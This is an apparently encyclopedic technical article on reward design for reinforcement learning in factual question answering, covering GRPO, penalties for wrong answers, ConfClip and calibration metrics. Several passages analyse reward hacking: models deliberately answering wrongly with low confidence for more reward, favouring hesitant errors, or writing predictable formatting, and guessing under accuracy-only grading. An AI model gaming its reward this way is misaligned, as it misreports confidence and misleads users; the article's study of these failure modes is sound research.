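# Confidence-shaped reward functions in reinforcement learning for factual question answering

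## Why rewarding only correct answers teaches a model to guess

Confidence-shaped rewards are training signals for language models that answer factual questions. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a program gives each reply a score called the reward, and training updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The ordinary reward for a factual question depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. A confidence-shaped reward also depends on the model's confidence, which can mean a percentage it writes beside the answer, the probability it assigns to its own words, or its choice between answering and writing "I don't know". Researchers design such rewards to reduce hallucinations, the plausible false statements that models produce when they lack a fact, and to make a model's confidence a usable guide to whether its answer is right.

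Much of this work starts from the complaint that rewarding only correct answers gives a model no reason to decline to answer. To check this with arithmetic, suppose a model answers question A correctly with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.1. A might ask for the capital of a mid-sized country, B for the year a minor treaty took effect, and C for the birthday of a provincial official.

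### One question through GRPO

The correctness-only reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe it as the standard choice for training reasoning models, under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). The rewards are called verifiable because a program can check the answer without a person judging it.

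Something must still turn the rewards into an update. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples several replies to the same question and uses their average reward as the yardstick. Each reply then gets an advantage:

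advantage = (reward of the reply − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight replies to question B and three of them are right. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 3/8 = 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(3 × 5)/8 ≈ 0.484. A right reply gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. GRPO assigns a reply's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO keeps the step small by clipping how far any token's probability can move and by penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model. This penalty is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is unrelated to the KL-based confidence rewards.

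For easier and harder questions, the replies in a group are mostly right or mostly wrong. When seven of eight replies are right, which is typical for A, each right reply gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. When only one of eight is right, which is typical for C, the lucky reply gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the large values to dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all replies get the same reward.

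If the replies to a question are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the question's success probability and G is the group size. With eight replies, this is 43% for both A and C and under 2% for B. They put the share of such groups at 44% on a large set of mathematics problems with measured success rates.

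Suppose one of the five unsuccessful replies to B is "I don't know". It does not match the reference answer, so its reward is 0 and its advantage is −0.77, the same as for a false answer. The update therefore discourages admitting ignorance as strongly as it discourages a false answer. If the eight replies to question C are six false answers and two refusals, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the difference between them. If one of the six guesses happens to be correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and both refusals get −0.38. A refusal can never get a positive advantage, because its reward of 0 is the lowest available and the group's mean reward can't fall below that.

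### The case against accuracy-only grading

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer or a refusal earns 0, an answer that is right with probability p earns p on average. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by answering questions A (0.9), B (0.4) and even C (0.1). A guess with no chance of being right earns the same as a refusal.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). Suppose a grader gives only 1 or 0, always gives 0 to refusals, and gives 1 to at least one of a finite set of plausible answers. The candidates' probabilities of being right must then add up to at least 1, so at least one candidate has a chance above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than refusing. This holds however unsure the model is about which answer is right.

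The *Nature* paper is mostly about the benchmarks developers use to compare and select models, and only indirectly about the reward used in training. An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), says that both training and evaluation reward guessing, and the arithmetic is the same for a training reward that counts only correct answers. The *Nature* paper also traces false answers to facts that appear only once in the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday, which leave no pattern to learn from. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model that has had only next-word training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could in principle replace those errors with refusals, but developers who pick models by accuracy have little incentive to do so.

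Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined the remaining 63.2%. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, got 76.8% wrong and declined only 2.6%. It was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. So o4-mini's earlier lead in accuracy came from its willingness to guess rather than from greater knowledge.

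Training results point the same way. *BARREL* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with plain GRPO, rewarding only correct answers, as a comparison for its own method, which adds a middle reward for refusing. The trained model refused 0.27% of test questions and got more than half wrong. But it had refused only 0.20% before this training, so the result shows that the correctness-only reward gave the model no reason to start refusing, rather than that it made the model stop.

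### Putting a price on wrong answers

The remedy of Kalai and colleagues is to charge for errors. A right answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the examiner picks. Answering then has the expected value

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. A threshold of 0.5 makes an error cost 1 point, 0.75 makes it cost 3, and 0.9 makes it cost 9. For the three questions the expected rewards are as follows.

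| Choice and scoring | A (p = 0.9) | B (p = 0.4) | C (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, correctness-only | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Answer, t = 0.25 (an error costs 1/3) | 0.87 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Answer, t = 0.5 (an error costs 1) | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Answer, t = 0.75 (an error costs 3) | 0.60 | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Refuse, under any of these | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under all three penalties, the model should answer A and refuse C. The choice of threshold affects only B, and mathematics can't settle that choice because the harm of a wrong answer depends on who is asking and why. For example, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

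Scoring a right answer 1, a refusal t and an error 0 creates the same incentives without negative marks. The two scales differ only by a shift and a stretch, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so both produce the same advantages. With negative marks and t = 0.5, the earlier group for question C has six false answers at −1 and two refusals at 0, which gives a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The refusals then get an advantage of +1.73 and the false answers −0.58, whereas the correctness-only reward gave all eight responses an advantage of zero.

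Kalai and colleagues tested the idea as a grading method, without training any models. They wrote the scoring rule into the prompt, and four frontier models refused more often as the stated threshold rose. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and refuses if the answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. With the rule in the prompt, it raised scores at every penalty. (With no penalty, the models had to answer, so the second step picked the better of the two answers instead.) The models were still poor at estimating their chances of being right. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had refused every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state a threshold, so a model that behaves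 well under a stated rule may not do so without one.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with PPO on arithmetic. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the penalty for t = 0.5. On arithmetic, the trained model refused 40% of questions and answered 32% wrongly, compared with 4.5% and 59% for the original model with no system prompt. On school word problems, which the training had not covered, it refused about half the questions and got 17.6% of the rest right, compared with 25.0% for the original. It had learned to refuse more without learning which word problems to refuse. These results come from mathematics and a small, old model, so they are limited evidence about factual recall, but they illustrate a distinction that the formula does not make explicit. The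 penalty determines whether a model should answer given p, but the model must also have or acquire the skill of estimating p.

### Three things called confidence

Papers in this area use "confidence" for three quantities, so it is easy to mistakenly compare results about different things.

*Stated confidence*, often called verbalized confidence in the literature, is a number the model writes next to its answer, such as "80%". The squared-error rewards are calculated from this number, and so are logarithmic rewards. In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), for example, the reward is roughly the logarithm of the stated probability if the answer is right and the logarithm of one minus that probability if it is wrong.

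*Sequence probability* is the probability that the model gives to its own text. A program computes it from the model's output probabilities, and it never appears in the reply. For a reply of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.32. The product shrinks with every token added, so most authors average in some way. *ConfClip* (2025) takes the geometric mean over the whole response, here 0.75, while the baseline in *Rewarding Doubt* uses the plain average, 0.78. *SCARL* (2026) keeps the unaveraged sum of log-probabilities, on the grounds that the replies in a group all answer the same prompt, so differences in length reflect the model's behaviour. None of these is a probability that the answer is true. A model can give high probability to the wording of a false answer, or split its probability between two phrasings of the same correct answer. ConfClip therefore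 doesn't strictly reward reported confidence, since the model doesn't report any.

The *choice to answer or refuse* is the coarsest of the three forms of confidence because it has only two values. Kalai and colleagues' penalty and BARREL's middle reward both act on this choice. The choice is closely linked to stated confidence, because anyone who knows that a model is 40% sure can work out whether it should answer at any threshold. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this link exact by adding up the t/(1 − t) penalty over a range of thresholds, which gives a reward on the stated number.

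KL-based rewards use "confidence" in different senses. Some pull the model's confidence towards a measured success rate. Others push its word probabilities away from a uniform distribution, so their sense of confidence is closer to sequence probability.

### Measuring confidence and refusal

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Suppose a model answers ten questions, stating 90% confidence on five and 60% on the other five. It gets four of the first five right (80%) and two of the others (40%).

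To calculate *expected calibration error* (ECE), answers are grouped into bins by confidence. ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its success rate, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. A lower ECE is better. Damani and colleagues use ten bins. In the example, the gaps are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, each for half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer contributes 0.01 and a wrong one contributes 0.81. The score over the ten answers is 0.225. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

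*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 ≈ 0.71. A value of 0.5 means the confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

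These measures can disagree. If the model had stated 60% on all ten questions, its ECE would be a perfect 0, because six of the ten answers were right, but its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. The Brier score, which depends on both calibration and ranking, would be 0.24, slightly worse than before. Damani and colleagues found the opposite case. When they used the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence, it ranked answers better than any other method they tried (AUROC 0.72) but had a poor ECE of 0.36. The probabilities are nearly all high because the reasoning has already settled on an answer by the time the model writes it. A low ECE also doesn't mean few hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% has no calibration error.

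Models that may refuse need other measures. Xu and colleagues define three, which BARREL adopts. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions answered correctly. *Truthfulness* is the share either answered correctly or refused. Refusing everything gives a truthfulness of 100%, so they add *reliability*:

reliability = answer rate × truthfulness + refusal rate × accuracy

Reliability weights truthfulness by the share of questions a model answers and accuracy by the share it refuses. These weights are meant to make a model that answers nearly everything more cautious and one that refuses nearly everything more willing to answer. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini has an accuracy of 16.0%, a truthfulness of 79.2% and an answer rate of 36.8%, so its reliability is 0.368 × 79.2 + 0.632 × 16.0 ≈ 39%. The reliability of o4-mini is only about 23%, although its accuracy is higher.

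The reliability formula simplifies to accuracy + r(1 − r), where r is the refusal rate. The bonus for refusing therefore grows until the model refuses half of the questions and then shrinks. If a model knows the answers to only 10% of the questions on a test, answering those and refusing the rest gives it a reliability of 0.10 + 0.09 = 19%. If it refuses only half of the questions and answers the other 40% falsely, its reliability is 0.10 + 0.25 = 35%. On a hard enough test, then, a model can score higher by giving some false answers instead of honest refusals, so a reliability figure means little without the refusal rate.

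### What happens to a stated confidence

The correctness-only reward depends on the answer and ignores any confidence stated with it. On question A, a model receives 0.9 on average whether it states 90%, 5% or 100%; on C it receives 0.1 whatever it states. Tan and colleagues call this reward only "weakly" resistant to confidence reward hacking, their term for deliberately answering wrongly with low confidence because that earns more reward than an honest attempt. A model can't gain by doing this here, since a wrong answer always receives 0. But it also gains nothing by stating its confidence honestly, because infinitely many other policies for choosing the number earn the same average reward.

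Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with the correctness-only reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They asked the trained model for a confidence only at test time. Accuracy had risen from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, an ECE of 0.37 and a Brier score of 0.37. A model that wrote "100%" beside every answer would produce the same three figures, because its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and its ECE and Brier score would both equal the share of wrong answers, 37%. The match is as close on six other datasets, where accuracy was 53.9%, AUROC was 0.50, and ECE and Brier score were both 0.46.

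ECE on HotpotQA improved from 0.53 before training, but only because more answers were right. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46. A reward that ignores the model's stated confidence cannot by itself explain why that confidence rose, so the cause must lie somewhere in the training process.

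## Rewards weighted by the model's own probability: ConfClip

The simplest way to bring confidence into the reward is to multiply the correctness reward by the probability the model gave to its own words, as *ConfClip* (Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Ant Group, September 2025) does. When the model gives a reply a high sequence probability, the reward is larger if the reply is right and the penalty is larger if it is wrong. *ConfClip* trained only on mathematics, so the reward's effect on factual question answering has to be inferred mostly from the formula.

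### Building the reward

ConfClip motivates its reward by comparing the model to a student. A student who answers correctly without much confidence has probably guessed, so the reasoning deserves little credit. A student who is sure of a wrong answer has misunderstood something badly and should get the heaviest penalty. In the paper's example, a model that says the capital of France "is" Paris should earn more than one that says it "should be" Paris, and a confident "London" should earn the least.

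The confidence, written s below, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole reply. ConfClip doesn't use the probability of the final answer alone, because a reasoning model's answer is usually determined before the model writes it.

Multiplying the usual reward of 1 or 0 by s would change nothing for wrong answers, which would all still get 0. ConfClip therefore sets the reward for a wrong answer to −1 first:

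reward = s if the answer is right, −s if it is wrong

Changing the reward for a wrong reply from 0 to −1 would have no effect by itself, since GRPO cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. It matters because wrong replies with different values of s now get different rewards. The four-token reply from the previous section, with s ≈ 0.75, earns +0.75 if it is right and −0.75 if it is wrong.

The last step keeps the reward within a range:

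reward = clip(s, 1 − ε, 1) if right, clip(−s, −1, ε − 1) if wrong

Clipping replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. The experiments use ε = 0.2, so a correct reply earns between 0.8 and 1 and a wrong one between −1 and −0.8. This removes much of the original weighting by the model's probability. A lucky guess with s = 0.1 earns 0.8, the same as a correct reply with s = 0.75 and only 0.2 less than a correct reply the model was certain of.

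The value of s depends on the parameters being updated, but ConfClip doesn't say whether training holds s constant when it computes the gradient. GRPO programs normally compute rewards before the update and treat them as constants, and *SCARL* says that its confidence weight is a fixed coefficient, computed from the probabilities at sampling time. For long replies the choice should make little difference. The gradient of s is s/L times the gradient of the reply's log-probability, where L is the number of tokens. Before any normalization, letting s vary would therefore multiply each reply's contribution to the gradient by 1 + 1/L, an increase of half a percent for a reply of 200 tokens.

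### How a wrong answer gets a positive advantage

Without clipping, ConfClip's training runs collapsed because of how GRPO compares replies within a group. Suppose the model writes seven replies to a hard question. One is right with s = 0.3, three are wrong with s = 0.9, and three are wrong with s = 0.1.

| Replies | Reward, unclipped | Advantage | Reward, clipped | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
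| One right, s = 0.3 | +0.3 | +1.48 | +0.8 | +2.44 |
| Three wrong, s = 0.9 | −0.9 | −1.11 each | −0.9 | −0.49 each |
| Three wrong, s = 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.62 each | −0.8 | −0.32 each |

The mean of the unclipped rewards is −0.39, so a wrong reply with a reward of −0.1 is above average and gets a positive advantage. The three hesitant errors have a combined advantage of +1.85, compared with +1.48 for the right reply, so the update reinforces hesitant errors more than the right answer. Early in training on difficult problems, when most groups look like this one, the model can learn to write wrong answers to which it assigns a low probability, because these are penalized least.

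Clipping lowers the reward of the hesitant errors to −0.8, below the new mean of −0.61, so every wrong reply now has a negative advantage. With seven replies and ε = 0.2, this always happens if at least one reply is right. With 14 replies, which ConfClip used for its larger model, there are rare exceptions. For example, if one reply is right with s = 0.8, twelve are wrong with s = 1 and one is wrong with s = 0.8, the wrong reply with s = 0.8 gets an advantage of +0.12. This hardly matters, since the right reply gets +3.58.

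Groups with no right reply are a bigger problem. Suppose all seven replies are wrong, three with s = 0.9 and four with s = 0.1. Clipping narrows the gap between their rewards from 0.8 to 0.1, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which has shrunk by the same factor. The low-confidence errors get an advantage of +0.87 and the high-confidence ones −1.15, with or without clipping. On question C, which the model gets right with probability 0.1, all seven replies are wrong in 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of groups. In these groups, the model can learn only from the differences in confidence between its errors.

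ConfClip presents the smaller penalty for hesitant errors as an advantage because it should encourage the model to try less predictable lines of reasoning, one of which may solve the problem. That is plausible in mathematics, where a different method can lead to the answer. It is less convincing when the model never learned the fact in question, such as an official's birthday, because a less probable date is still a guess.

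In an all-wrong group, clipping sets a floor on the penalty. Once every wrong reply has an s below 0.8, they all get a reward of −0.8, so every advantage is zero and training stops pushing confidence down. Without clipping, it would keep doing so, because a wrong reply with s = 0.01 is penalized less than one with s = 0.1. This floor may explain why clipped training stays stable, even though clipping doesn't change the result in the all-wrong example above.

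The same thing happens in reverse for question A, where 48% of groups contain seven right replies. The model learns nothing from such a group under the correctness-only reward, whereas ConfClip favours the replies with the highest s. ConfClip can therefore make the model more confident in its wording on questions it already answers well.

### The same formula applied to a stated confidence

A model can't simply choose its sequence probability, but it is useful to ask what would happen if it could. Suppose the model writes a confidence c between 0 and 1 next to its answer and receives +c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong. If it is right with probability p, the expected reward is

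p × c − (1 − p) × c = (2p − 1)c

This expected reward is linear in c, so the best choice is always at one end of the range. The model should state 1 if p is above 0.5 and 0 if p is below it. For A, B and C it should state 100%, 0% and 0%, when the honest figures are 90%, 40% and 10%. We can learn from the stated number only whether p is above or below 0.5.

The table compares an honest attempt at each question with a deliberate error, taking the best c in each case.

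| | A (p = 0.9) | B (p = 0.4) | C (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best c for an honest attempt, unclipped | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected reward | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Deliberate error, unclipped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best c for an honest attempt, clipped | 1 | any value up to 0.8 | any value up to 0.8 |
| Expected reward | 0.80 | −0.16 | −0.64 |
| Deliberate error, clipped | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

Without clipping, an honest attempt at B or C earns 0 at best, the same as a deliberate error with c = 0. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive to try on questions it is more likely to get wrong than right. Clipping restores that incentive by penalizing every error by at least 0.8, however low the stated confidence. An honest attempt then earns 0.64 more than a deliberate error on B and 0.16 more on C. But the stated confidence becomes even less informative, since every value from 0 to 0.8 earns the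 same reward.

ConfClip also gives the model no reason to refuse. "I don't know" counts as a wrong reply and earns −0.8 at best. If the model writes it as a stock phrase, with high probability on every word, the reward is close to −1. An ideal learner would therefore attempt all three questions, as it would under the correctness-only reward. If refusals earned 0 instead, answering would be better than refusing only when (2p − 1)s was positive, which requires p to be above 0.5.

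Sequence probability is only partly comparable to a stated confidence, because a model can change this probability only by changing how it writes. Training can still move a model towards replies to which it assigns higher or lower probability, and the collapse without clipping suggests that this happens.

### What happened in training

ConfClip trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, for one pass through the training set of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The 3B model wrote seven replies to each problem and the 7B model wrote 14. The comparison runs used plain GRPO for both models and, for the 7B model only, also GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a relative of GRPO that limits the size of updates per reply instead of per token.

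The tests were MATH, GSM8K (school word problems), the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME (an invitational competition for American school students), and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many subjects). The figures are percentages of correct answers, and those for AIME are averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model and training | MATH | GSM8K | AIME24 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
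| 3B, GRPO | 63.07 | 78.39 | 1.77 | 39.43 |
| 3B, GRPO with ConfClip | 64.34 | 79.23 | 5.21 | 39.84 |
| 7B, GRPO | 71.49 | 82.26 | 6.25 | 50.34 |
| 7B, GRPO with ConfClip | 72.36 | 85.22 | 6.53 | 50.17 |
| 7B, GSPO | 71.94 | 84.00 | 4.27 | 50.37 |
| 7B, GSPO with ConfClip | 72.73 | 84.88 | 5.41 | 50.71 |

ConfClip did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but seven of the 11 gains are under one point. The 3B model's gain of 0.84 points on GSM8K, for example, is 11 more correct answers out of 1,319. By comparison, plain GRPO had already raised the same model's MATH score by almost 33 points. The paper reports one result per setting, without repeated runs to measure chance variation, so each small gain is weak evidence on its own. The consistency across comparisons is somewhat stronger evidence.

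The AIME results are even noisier. ConfClip also counted the problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts. By that measure, the 3B model rose from four problems to six, and the 7B model trained with GSPO fell from seven to five.

The largest gain on GSM8K, nearly three points, came from the 7B model with GRPO. ConfClip attributes this gain to larger models having more accurate confidence, but it didn't measure that accuracy, and the same model gained only 0.88 points with GSPO. On MMLU-Pro, the benchmark that comes closest to testing factual knowledge, the differences were +0.41, −0.17 and +0.34 points, too small to suggest that the method affects a model's knowledge or recall.

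Early in training, the models trained with ConfClip also wrote replies about as long as the baseline's, but later their replies were shorter and scored higher. The paper shows this in a plot without giving numbers. The reward probably explains the shorter replies. Models tend to give lower probabilities to the words that carry their reasoning, so on a problem the model can already solve, a reply with fewer hesitations and detours has a higher s and gets a larger reward.

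To test the clipping, ConfClip trained a GSPO model with the unclipped reward. Within a few steps, the model produced only wrong answers. By the end, its replies had probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than those of the model trained with clipping, as the explanation based on hesitant errors predicts. Clipping prevented this collapse, but the model trained with it was about as confident overall as one trained with plain GSPO.

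The paper doesn't report calibration. It gives no ECE, Brier score or AUROC for the trained models, so the results don't show whether s predicts which answers are right any better after training.

### Other ways to weight errors by probability

Weighting rewards by confidence can make more use of groups with no right reply if the method handles them separately. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) looked for a use for these groups in *Don't Waste Mistakes*. Even with 16 replies per problem, such groups made up nearly 45% of the total early in one of their training runs and about 35% at the end.

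They derive the penalty from a statistical model. Suppose the probability that a reply is right is proportional to the probability the model gives it, and fit this assumption to the observed right and wrong replies by maximum likelihood. Each right reply then enters the update with a weight of 1, and each wrong one with a negative weight that grows with the model's confidence in it. In practice, the reward for a wrong reply is

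−(1/G) × s/(D − s)

where G is the group size and s is the same length-averaged probability as in ConfClip, taken from the model that wrote the replies. In an all-wrong group, D is twice the highest s in the group. The most confident error therefore gets −1/G and the others get something closer to zero. Right replies still get 1. Because all the penalties in a group add up to less than 1, a single right reply keeps the group's mean above zero, and no wrong reply can get a positive advantage whatever the group size.

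When every answer in a group is wrong, Feng and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, and they multiply the result by 0.25. In the earlier group, with three errors at 0.9 and four at 0.1, the errors at 0.1 get an advantage of about +0.014, one sixtieth of their advantage under ConfClip. The advantage is still positive, but it now only weakly supplements the signal from groups that contain a right answer.

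After training on mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 56.6% accuracy on MATH over two runs with ConfClip, compared with 54.1% with GRPO. Qwen-2.5-3B averaged 68.6% with ConfClip and 67.1% with GRPO. A separate experiment with the Llama model suggests that much of the benefit came from groups in which every answer was wrong. Changing the reward only in those groups raised accuracy from 56.9% to 58.1%, while changing it only in groups with both right and wrong answers raised it to 57.4%. Changing it in both kinds of group raised accuracy to 58.6%. Training remained stable for more than 1,000 steps.

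A simpler option is to discard the all-wrong groups, as Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do in *ConSteer-RL* because they noticed that low-confidence errors could otherwise get undeserved credit. They also discard all-right groups. With eight replies per question, discarding both kinds would remove 43% of the groups for questions like A and C. In the remaining groups, the reward is 1 + 0.15 × confidence for a right reply and −(1 + 0.15 × confidence) for a wrong one, so every error gets a penalty of at least 1. The fixed 1 serves the same purpose as ConfClip's clipping, without treating all replies below some confidence as equally confident. However, if the model could choose its confidence freely, it would still maximize its expected reward by choosing 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below 0.5.

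Miao and colleagues also found that sequence probabilities are often too similar to be very useful. For two Qwen3 models, more than 70% of replies had a geometric mean between 0.9 and 1. They spread the values out by raising them to a power. For these models the power is 2, so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.95 becomes 0.90. Averaged over seven mathematics tests, their method beat GRPO by 4.0 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 2.6 on Qwen3-4B and 2.3 on Qwen3-8B. But these figures use the power that worked best for each model on the same tests. With the plain geometric mean, which ConfClip uses, the differences were +1.3, +0.7 and −1.1 points.

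Measuring confidence only on the boxed final answer, or only on the last part of the reply, gave values clustered even closer to 1 and slightly lower average accuracy. This supports using the whole reply, as ConfClip does. Miao and colleagues add that a narrow window encourages the model to earn reward by writing predictable formatting.

### The nearest test on factual questions

No published work appears to have trained ConfClip itself on factual questions. The closest is a reward that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, tested on three sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Their models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received five Wikipedia passages with each question, so the task combined reading with recall. The reward for an answer is

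±1 − 0.5 × (c − y)²

where c is the plain average of the token probabilities and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training holds c fixed when it computes the gradient. If a model could choose c freely, the squared term would make the true probability of being right the best choice, whereas ConfClip's formula favours the extremes. A right answer always earns at least 0.5 and a wrong one never more than −1, so low confidence can't make an error attractive. Refusals have a separate reward, which depends on how often the other replies to the same question are right.

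On Natural Questions, the Llama model answered 27.5% of questions correctly and 36.6% wrongly when a prompt told it to refuse if unsure. After training, it answered 26.5% correctly and 12.1% wrongly. Most of this improvement remained when Zhang and colleagues removed the confidence term and kept the refusal reward; the model then answered 27.4% correctly and 13.5% wrongly. On this dataset, weighting answers by confidence therefore reduced wrong answers by 1.4 percentage points and correct answers by 0.9 points.

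ECE fell on all three datasets for both models, for example from 0.32 to 0.19 for the Llama model on Natural Questions. But ECE covers only the questions a model answers. The trained model refused many questions it would have got wrong, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 43% to 69%. For an overconfident model, a rise of that size can reduce ECE even if its confidence doesn't fall. Zhang and colleagues compare ECE only with the untrained model, so we can't tell whether the confidence term improved calibration without a figure for the version that lacks it.

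## KL-based rewards: matching a success rate or moving away from uniform

"KL-based" can describe two rewards with opposite effects. One is highest when the confidence a model states matches how often it is right. The other increases as the model's next-token probabilities move further from a uniform distribution, whether or not the answer is true. On question C, which the model gets right with probability 0.1, the first reward is highest when the model states 10% confidence, and the second is highest when the model is certain.

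Both rewards are separate from the KL penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during GRPO, though a training run can use that penalty with either one.

The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q, written KL(P, Q), is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value.

| | P | Q | What training does to KL(P, Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
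| Logarithmic score | Right or wrong, with the true probabilities | Right or wrong, with the stated probabilities | Shrinks it |
| Self-certainty | Uniform over the vocabulary | The model's next-token probabilities | Increases it |
| KL penalty | The trained model's replies | The starting model's replies | Keeps it small |

### The logarithmic score

Suppose a model states a confidence c next to its answer. The logarithmic score pays log c if the answer is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong, using natural logarithms. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is

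p log c + (1 − p) log(1 − c)

Now replace log c with log p − log(p/c), and log(1 − c) with log(1 − p) − log((1 − p)/(1 − c)). Collecting the terms gives

expected score = [p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)] − [p log(p/c) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − c))]

The first bracket is −H(p), where H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. The second bracket is KL(p, c), so the expected score is −H(p) − KL(p, c). Since H(p) doesn't depend on c, the model can raise its expected score only by reducing the divergence, which is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise. *Rewarding Doubt* proves that c = p is best by setting a derivative to zero. The identity also shows that any other choice of c lowers the expected score by KL(p, c).

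If the model states 90% on question B, where p is 0.4, the cost is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) ≈ 0.75.

| | A (p = 0.9) | B (p = 0.4) | C (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best stated confidence | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Expected score at that confidence | −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| KL cost of stating 90% | 0 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| Expected score when stating 90% | −0.33 | −1.42 | −2.08 |

A model that reports its true confidence gets the same reward on C as on A, because its confidence in the outcome is the same for both. The score therefore rewards predicting whether an answer is right, regardless of whether it is. This is harmless if training leaves the answers unchanged, but it becomes a problem when the same reward also trains the answers.

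### Clipping and estimated success rates

A model that states 100% and is wrong scores log 0, which is minus infinity, and a single such reply would make the average reward in its batch useless. *Rewarding Doubt* therefore treats any confidence below 0.001 as 0.001 and any above 0.999 as 0.999, so the worst possible score is about −6.9. (This is the rule in its text. The formula it prints for wrong answers would still give log 0 at full confidence.)

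The clipping point also determines how likely an answer must be to be correct before a model should report full confidence. The models in *Rewarding Doubt* state confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Moving from 9 to 10 raises the reward by about 0.10 if the answer is right and lowers it by 4.6 if it is wrong, so 10 has the higher expected reward only when p is above roughly 0.98. If the clipping point were 0.01, that threshold would be 0.96.

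The logarithmic score doesn't require knowing the success rate p, which can't be observed directly. Each reward depends on the stated confidence and whether one answer was right, and the average reward over many answers is highest when the confidence equals p. Another option is to sample a group of replies, use the fraction that are right as an estimate of p, and set the reward to minus the KL divergence between the distributions defined by the estimate and the confidence. The order of the two distributions in the divergence then makes a large difference.

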